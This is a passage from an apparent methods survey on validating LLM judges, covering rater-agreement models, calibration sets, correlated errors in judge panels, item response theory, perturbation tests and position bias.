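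A single agreement figure doesn't provide this information. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), point out that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly. They recommend a model that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed for errors in patient records. The model treats the true labels as unknown and gives each rater a separate confusion table. A computer estimates the labels and the tables in alternation:

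1. Give each item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate each rater's confusion table and how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Step 3 can give a different answer from the majority of raters, as in this example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter. Suppose 20% of outputs are good, and three raters judge the same output.

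| Rater | Share of good outputs accepted | Share of bad outputs accepted | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Accept |
| B | 65% | 30% | Accept |
| C | 90% | 20% | Reject |

If the raters' errors are independent, the probability that an output is good and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is bad and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that this output is good is therefore

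0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11.

C's rejection outweighs the other two verdicts, partly because few outputs are good. Even if half of all outputs were good, though, the probability would be only 0.34.

It may seem circular to estimate accuracy without knowing the truth, but the pattern of agreement contains the necessary information. Suppose raters D, E and F are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. D and E will agree on 54% of outputs, D and F on 58%, and E and F on 66%. Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can calculate F's accuracy f:

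(2f − 1)² = (2 × 0.58 − 1)(2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.54 − 1) = 0.64, so f = 0.9.

The equation also has the solution f = 0.1, in which all three raters are usually wrong. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out, so the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance, and that assumption may be false if voters are dishonest.

The model handles some bad raters well. If a rater accepts 90% of outputs regardless of quality, their verdicts don't affect the result, because each verdict multiplies both probabilities by the same number. A consistently strict rater can still be useful, because their acceptance is strong evidence that the output is good.

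Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on the meanings of 45 English words in context, with labels from up to 25 online workers per sentence. It gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The workers' labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

But high certainty can be misleading if the raters make the same mistakes. In an earlier project, annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. The Dawid–Skene model assumes independent errors, so it would treat such agreement as strong evidence for the wrong label. Later models add a difficulty level for each item, which helps if raters split on hard items but not if they all give the same wrong answer.

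### Items with several defensible verdicts

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each item has one true label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict. Many studies hide such cases by asking raters to choose a single option.

For example, suppose ten people rate two comments for toxicity. They all think "not toxic" is the only reasonable verdict on the first comment. On the second, they all think either verdict is reasonable but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. The two comments get identical ratings. An LLM judge might also accept either verdict on the second comment but output "toxic" when it has to choose. The study would count this as an error, although the judge and the raters accept the same verdicts.

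Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 language models, judges selected with the usual method, which allows raters only one verdict per item, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the recommended ratings. Clearer instructions can also help by leaving only one reasonable verdict per item. In simulations, one rating per item on such a task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous task.

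If a designer has only single-choice ratings, keeping all of them is still better than reducing them to one label. A majority vote labels a comment "toxic" whether six or all ten of its raters chose that label. With all the ratings, the designer can ask an LLM judge to estimate what share of people would call the comment toxic, and compare the estimate with the share of raters who did.

The distribution alone doesn't show why people disagree. A split of six to four could mean that four people were careless, that they had stricter standards or that the comment was ambiguous. Analysts can investigate the cause if a dataset includes each rating with an anonymous rater ID, but Pandita and colleagues note that researchers commonly combine the ratings before publishing the data.

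### The ceiling on agreement with human labels

Rater noise also limits how closely an automatic scorer can agree with human labels. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each rating as a true score plus an independent error. If R is the reliability of the average human rating, even a scorer that always gives the true score has a correlation of only √R with that average.

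In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with two raters per essay, the agreement between raters is about 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.67, so the ceiling is √0.67, or about 0.82. A scorer that makes errors as large as one human rater's would reach √(0.50 × 0.67), or about 0.58. (Uto measures agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and shows that it behaves much like a correlation here.)

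A good scorer can agree with the average of two ratings more closely than the raters agree with each other, because the average contains less noise than either rating. Agreement between two raters is therefore too low a ceiling for judging a scorer, though researchers often use it as one. On ELLIPSE, one scoring model reached 0.69, although with a different split of the data. That is well above the 0.50 between two raters but short of 0.82, the ceiling for agreement with the average.

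Many raters can produce a reliable average even if each one is noisy. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used 140 English speeches, each scored by about 80 raters. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39, and a single rater's correlation with the consensus was about 0.62. But the consensus was reliable enough that a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82, which was better than 81% of the individual raters but well below that limit.

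The same reasoning applies to pass/fail verdicts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, reports that pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of 90 responses, and that an LLM judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time. It concludes that the judge was about as consistent with people as they were with each other. But if two equally accurate raters with independent errors agree 88.9% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time, which is how often a perfect judge would agree with them. The judge's 86.7% implies an accuracy of about 92%. With only 90 responses, the 88.9% could be off by six points in either direction.

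Testing a judge only on items where the raters agree removes most of the noise, but those items tend to be easier. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters all agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those, the judge matched them 93% of the time with yes/no verdicts and 63% with a rating scale, and it did worse where the raters disagreed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the average correlation between nine raters was 0.97 across 300 responses, so noise in the human ratings would explain little of a judge's poor performance on that test.

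Uto's ceiling assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters prefer longer essays regardless of quality, they agree with each other more often, and the ceiling is too high for a scorer that measures only quality. A scorer that also gives longer essays higher scores could then match the human labels more closely than one that measures quality perfectly.

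## Measuring an LLM judge against trusted labels

LLM judges became standard after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with these raters on 85% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

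Both figures leave out ties. With ties included, both are much lower, but GPT-4 still agreed with the human raters (66% of comparisons) about as often as the raters agreed with each other (63%).

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although it agreed with 84.9% of the human labels.

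Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The rest arises because their kappa includes comparisons that people called a tie, while their raw agreement leaves them out. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.48 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 65%, on all comparisons. For a judge with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48, ties therefore account for about 20 of the 37 points and chance for the other 17.

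Disagreement among human raters also limits a judge's kappa. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that people agreed with each other on 82.7% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of only 0.48. The best judges may therefore agree with a human rater about as well as another person would.

### Easy comparisons and hard ones

The chatbots in the 2023 study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant, so many of the comparisons were easy. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

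A judge's average accuracy can hide how much worse it does on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, where random guessing would be right on 50%. If 80% of the calibration set is easy, the judge's overall accuracy is about 90%. But if a designer uses it to compare two models of similar quality, most comparisons will be hard and its accuracy will be closer to 60%.

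JudgeBench contains 350 harder items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness rather than preference. The table shows some of Norman and colleagues' results.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 96.4% | 0.84 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2) | 95.6% | 0.88 (1) |
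| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 66.4% | 0.28 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 (7) | 81.2% | 0.61 (9) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 (8) | 66.7% | 0.31 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 86.8% | 0.72 (5) |

Llama 3.3 70B scores almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench but far below it on JudgeBench. Its drop is the largest change in rank between benchmarks, which the paper gives as 14 places in its summary and 15 in its full results. Some of the changes in rank are noise, because the judges ranked 5 to 17 on MT-Bench all have kappas between 0.43 and 0.47, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03.

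The settings matter too. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt some judges more than others. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) left reasoning on and asked judges to find errors in difficult chains of reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, ten points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which missed 37.5% of the errors. The tasks also differed, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the reversal. A judge's rank on a public benchmark is therefore a weak guide to its performance on another task.

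### Why one agreement figure is not enough

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the National University of Singapore's study of feedback on student programs. Fourteen models both wrote and judged the feedback, and experts labelled the feedback from six of them. Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with these rates would still agree with the experts about 91% of the time. A judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had slightly lower agreement but made the opposite kind of error, as the table shows.

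| | Judge of legal answers | Typical judge of student feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are correct | 72% | 92.5% |
| Agreement with people | 88% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 96% |
| Specificity | 97% | 25% |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The legal judge often rejected answers that were correct but lacked detail, and understated the model's score by 10 points. The typical feedback judge would overstate the average score by only 2 points, because there was little invalid feedback to wrongly accept. With the same error rates, it would score a model at about 86% even if only half of the model's feedback were valid.

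Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but had the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

### Building the calibration set

To avoid these problems, a designer can check a judge in six steps:

1. Draw outputs from the models and difficulty levels that the judge will really score.
2. Include enough wrong outputs to measure specificity.
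3. Have experts label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models.
4. Run the judge with its final prompt and settings, and count any verdicts that the scoring program can't read.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with a confidence interval.
6. Repeat the check after any change to the judge or its prompt.

The number of wrong outputs in the sample determines how precisely the designer can measure specificity. If 7.5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 of them. A judge that rejects 12 of the 15 has a measured specificity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 93%. With 100 wrong outputs and the same measured specificity, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

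One way to find more wrong outputs is to label a larger share of the outputs the judge rejected, then scale up the number of errors found in the accepted sample to estimate the total among all accepted outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 900 outputs and rejects 100. Experts label 100 of the accepted outputs and find 5 wrong, then label all the rejected ones and find 40 wrong. Scaled up to all 900 accepted outputs, the 5 errors become about 45, so the judge caught 40 of about 85 wrong outputs, a specificity of 47%. Without scaling up, the specificity would appear to be 40/45, or 89%.

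Experts can also plant errors in correct outputs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 solutions from correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each, they picked a target grade from 0 to 7 at random and added mistakes to match. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so a calibration set should include some natural errors too.

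Blind labelling becomes difficult when the outputs are long. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues had to evaluate 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. Their experts read AI-written summaries and lists of possible errors before deciding, and also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If the experts repeated these tools' mistakes, the measured accuracy of LLM judges similar to the tools could be too high.

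Many published checks are much simpler. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about the EU AI Act, a reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 sampled cases. This suggests a true agreement rate above 93%. But if only 5 of the 50 answers were wrong, the judge's specificity could be as low as 48%.

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) accepts its judge if people disagree with no more than 20% of a sample of verdicts. A judge that marked every proof correct would meet this standard whenever at least 80% of the proofs were correct. If the judge fails, the procedure reruns the evaluation, which gives the judge another chance to pass by luck.

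The last step matters because a newer judge isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with the next larger or newer version in 18 tests. Only two showed a reliable improvement, both for the upgrade from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. A model's score may change after a judge upgrade even if the model's outputs are the same.

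### Problems the judge cannot solve

Some judges solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the output. Such a judge accepts a correct output only if its own answer is also correct, so if it can solve 60% of the problems that the tested model got right, its sensitivity is about 60%. It also accepts a wrong output whenever it makes the same mistake, which is likely if the two models have similar weaknesses.

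A judge can accept wrong answers even to problems it can solve. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to mathematics questions, it accepted them in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve some of these problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. Having GPT-4 write its solution in a separate conversation, then using that solution as the reference, reduced the failures to 3. Seeing the wrong answers had therefore caused much of the problem.

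Finding a mistake in a proof can be easier than writing the proof, so judges may still be useful on problems they can't solve themselves. The Ramanujan Challenge was a set of ten research-level problems in number theory. When it opened in July 2026, leading models couldn't solve any of them in a single attempt. Sorani and colleagues later had three newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, classify the submitted proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The judges agreed with the experts on 66.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.50. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched the experts 39.4% of the time.

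The same judges did worse on the code that came with the proofs. They agreed with the experts on 54.2% of verdicts, the same as if they had always given the most common verdict, and were too lenient in 37.5% of cases. Running the code first and giving the judges the results, along with summaries of the submission, raised agreement to 63.3% and cut the share of verdicts that wrongly called code correct from 23.6% to 11.7%. On the proofs, a similar procedure made the judges stricter but didn't improve overall agreement.

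Judges also struggle to grade olympiad proofs. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 solutions, and none agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time.

A judge that makes mistakes on individual proofs may still rank models well. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models had a correlation with experts' averages of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. The paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. Mistakes can cancel out in an average, and it is easier to rank 14 models of very different ability than two similar ones.

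### Panels and shared errors

An evaluator can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

But judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Yang and colleagues use a formula that accounts for this. It predicts that the same three judges would reach only 82.5% with an error correlation of 0.4, and 80.5% with a correlation of 0.7.

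Asking the same model several times helps least. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. We can't use this example to judge how much improvement correlated errors prevent, because a judge that is usually wrong should get worse with independent votes, falling here to about 44% with three. The results from all the panels of repeated verdicts are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed a panel's accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that included the correlation missed by less than one.

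Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing between two responses, using the RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets.

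| Panel | Error correlation | Average judge | Majority vote | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 67.5% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Three judges, RewardBench | 0.56 | 92% | 93.3% | about 98% |
| Three judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 71% | 68.0% | about 80% |

Both studies convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges, and the three leading models to about 1.4. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

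Kohli's panel did only slightly better than its best member, which scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets it did worse than the best member. But an evaluator needs trusted labels to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel is still a reasonable choice because it usually beats the average judge.

Mistakes in the reference labels can exaggerate the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each make independent mistakes on another 4% of items. Each judge then appears to be about 92% accurate, and their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation for a panel of weaker models, but those models made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels mattered little.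 Bad labels could therefore explain part of the 0.56 correlation for the leading models. Some of the shared errors in Kohli's study may also come from ambiguous sentences on which people disagreed.

The benefit of adding judges shrinks quickly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and that going beyond three brought little further improvement. Adding weaker models can still help by making a panel's errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on RewardBench, twice as many as before, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate on RewardBench without the other models, at 93.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel was the most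 accurate, at 71.3%.

When most judges are too lenient, a majority vote is too lenient as well. In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. They propose a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to reject an output. With a threshold of 4 rejections out of 14 votes, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated score was 2.8 percentage points with the veto, compared with 4.8 with the majority vote.

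That error is small partly because false accepts and false rejects cancel out. With the same error rates, a model whose feedback was valid only 70% of the time would score about 88%. The researchers also needed expert labels to choose the threshold of four. A lower threshold would catch more invalid feedback, but no threshold could catch the 26% of invalid feedback that all 14 judges missed. A threshold of one could also make the panel reject as much as 42% of the valid feedback.

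A panel of judges needs a calibration set even when its members agree, because judges that share a mistake also agree. Some researchers check a panel only by measuring how often its members agree. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judges whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, and treated their majority verdict as a stable measurement.

Votes on the same output also aren't independent evidence in a statistical test. In simulated comparisons with ten judges and 100 pairs of responses, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but only 52% of the time when they counted each pair once.

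### What item response theory adds

When a judge's scores differ from people's, the judge may be inconsistent, or it may be consistently stricter or more lenient. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can help distinguish these cases. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, assume that each output has an underlying quality θ, and that the probability of a score of at least k is

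P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

The threshold β_k is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or more, so a strict judge has high thresholds. The value α measures how sharply the judge separates good outputs from bad. For an output one unit above the threshold, the probability of scoring k or more is 88% if α is 2 but only 62% if α is 0.5. An evaluator can adjust for a judge that is too strict, but not easily for one that barely distinguishes good outputs from bad.

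Choi and colleagues first test whether a judge stays consistent after small changes to its prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They compare its judgments with people's only after this test. They tested seven judges on 20 criteria for text and images, and no judge was consistent on all of them. For images, no judge met the standard for consistency on any criterion. More detailed instructions generally made the judges of text more consistent.

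The judges disagreed with people in two ways. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' quality estimates rose with the human scores, but at a different rate. On one image-quality task, their estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests that the judges and the people were assessing different things.

The consistency test doesn't need human labels, but it can't show whether the judge is right, because a judge that makes the same mistakes with every version of the prompt would pass. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics calculated without trusted labels describe the questions and the checklist, not the judge's accuracy.

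## Testing an LLM judge with changes that should not matter

Choi and colleagues could check a judge's consistency without human labels because they knew that a typo in the prompt shouldn't change the verdict. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits. A tester may not know the correct value of sin 1.234, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the program has a fault if its results for 1.234 and π − 1.234 differ by more than rounding error.

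Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a road network. It is hard to check that no shorter route exists, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

Failing such a test proves that a program has a fault, but a faulty program can still pass. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. It fails sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, because the left side comes to 0. A tester therefore needs at least one test that a constant output can't pass.

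### A set of tests for a judge

A perturbation test changes a judge's input in a way whose correct effect on the verdict is known in advance. If a judge gives an essay 4 points out of 6, it should still give it 4 after someone adds a blank line between paragraphs, even if nobody knows whether 4 is the right grade.

| Test | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | The verdict stays the same |
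| Order | The positions of the two answers | The judge picks the same answer in its new position |
| Layout | Blank lines, spaces or indentation | The verdict stays the same |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the output, but not its meaning | The verdict stays the same |
| Length | The number of words, but not the content | The verdict stays the same |
| Instructions | The wording of the criteria, but not their meaning | The verdict stays the same |
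| Real error | A good output, by adding a mistake that matters | The output fails or its score drops |

A judge that accepts every output, or calls every comparison a tie, passes all of these tests except the last, the real-error test. Without that test, a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the outputs could be the most consistent.

Whether a change should matter depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that layout may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source, but relevant to whether a text looks professional. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. When they applied seven ready-made tests to five criteria, the test fitted the criterion in only 25 of the 35 combinations, according to a majority vote of three GPT-5.2 verdicts. In those 25, about 15% of the test items were still faulty, mostly because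 the rewritten text didn't contain the intended change.

Faulty test items can make a good judge look unreliable. Deng and colleagues automatically altered students' science answers and found that paraphrasing hardly affected their judge's accuracy, while swapping words for synonyms reduced it the most. But some of the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the judge may have been right to reject those answers.

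A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so the tester has to compare the altered input with an identical repeat. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed, and calculated

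excess flips = flips after rewording − flips on identical repeats.

GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts when the policy was reworded, but it also changed 6.8% when the identical prompt was repeated, an excess of only 1.1 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash changed a similar share after rewording but only 1.1% on repeats, an excess of 7.6 points. Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning was often the most disruptive rewording. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on repeats.

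Weng and colleagues also tested a change that should matter by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. The judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. The largest excess for any harmless rewording was 10.4 points, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to harmless rewording as to real changes in policy.

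### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

In March 2026, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND published *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes an open-source tool that automates many of these tests. It works in four steps:

1. The user supplies a sample of outputs and the judge's instructions.
2. A language model rewrites the outputs, for example by paraphrasing them or making them break a rule.
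3. Another model checks whether the rewritten outputs deserve the intended verdict, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.
4. The judge scores the outputs, and the tool reports how often its verdicts match the intended ones.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models respond safely to harmful requests, and AgentHarm does the same for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The table shows the average percentage of verdicts that matched the intended ones on the first three benchmarks.

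| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer text | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter text | 47.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Real violation | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes cause judges more trouble than paraphrasing. That is true on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS the judges did much worse with paraphrased text.

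The percentages also mix instability with ordinary mistakes, because the tool compares each verdict with the intended label, not with the judge's own first verdict. If a judge gives an essay a 3 instead of the intended 4 both before and after someone adds a blank line, it fails the layout test even though the blank line had no effect. The repeat test gives a rough baseline. On PERSUADE, the judges did no worse after layout changes than on identical repeats, so these results are no evidence that layout affected the grades. On HarmBench, they did about 13 percentage points worse, which is better evidence of an effect.

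No judge was reliable on every dataset. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on HarmBench (73.9%) and FORTRESS (78.8%), but reached only 52.6% on PERSUADE. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead on PERSUADE, with 53.2%, but had the lowest average on FORTRESS.

The judges also made different kinds of errors on AgentHarm, where Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet. Opus recognised only 11 of the 16 records that the researchers had altered to include a violation, while the other three judges each recognised 14. On 16 records altered to follow the rules, Opus judged 15 correctly and Gemini 12. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records with violations by hand, mainly because of safety restrictions in the model that rewrote them.

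A high pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is accurate. Ludwick and Hsiao used ready-made tests from RAND's tool on 11 judges that assessed whether summaries were faithful to their sources. The rank correlation between the judges' pass rates and their performance against human labels was only 0.10, compared with 0.85 for tests that an AI agent had designed for this criterion. The tailored set had 165 valid items and RAND's had only 55, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also covers only one criterion.

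### How many items a test needs

Most of the tests in RAND's study used only ten items per benchmark, although the HarmBench percentages suggest 15 items for that benchmark. If a judge passes 9 of 10 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 60% to 98%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more items.

| Items | Passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
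| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

A perfect result on ten items isn't conclusive. A judge that fails on a quarter of items would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. It takes about 60 items without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

Measuring excess flips takes more items, because the tester has to separate the effect of the change from chance. Weng and colleagues planned for 300 items to detect an excess of 5 points and 200 to detect 7 points. A test with 100 items can reveal a serious fault, but not a small one. Each item should come from a different output, since ten versions of the same essay provide much less information than ten different essays.

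### How a repeatable judge can be biased by position

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. In 70 pairs, one answer is clearly better, and the judge always picks it. In the other 30, the answers are close, and the judge always picks whichever comes first. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changes no verdicts, but swapping the order changes which answer wins in 30 pairs. Over both orders, the judge picks the first answer in 130 of 200 comparisons, or 65%, while an unbiased judge would pick it in 50%.

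Norman and colleagues found two judges on MT-Bench that gave consistent verdicts on repeated runs but were biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer at rates within half a point of 50%.

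Measuring only a judge's average preference for one position can also miss verdicts that change when the order is swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model on pairwise comparisons from political science studies. The model picked the same winner in 98.6% of identical repeats, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the model favoured the second item. In the other, the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the average bias was close to zero. A tester should therefore report both the share of verdicts that change and the direction of the changes.

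The size of the effect varies with the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared chatbot replies containing advertising. Swapping the order of the replies produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24.4% of the time for the best one. Some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary run-to-run changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points away from 50% in Norman and colleagues' test. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second.

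The order of two answers affects a judge's verdict most when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench but 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

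A judge may have found a real difference between two papers even if its verdict changes when their order is swapped. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research paper and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose the sound paper in one order but not the other. In over 86% of these cases, the more capable models identified the planted flaw in their explanations. An evaluator who records every such disagreement as a tie loses these correct findings, so it may be better to have a person read the judge's explanations.

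### Which errors averaging can remove

Suppose answer X deserves d points more than answer Y, and the judge adds a bonus of b points to whichever answer comes first. X's score minus Y's score is then d + b when X comes first and d − b when Y comes first. Averaging the two orders gives d, so the position bonus cancels out.

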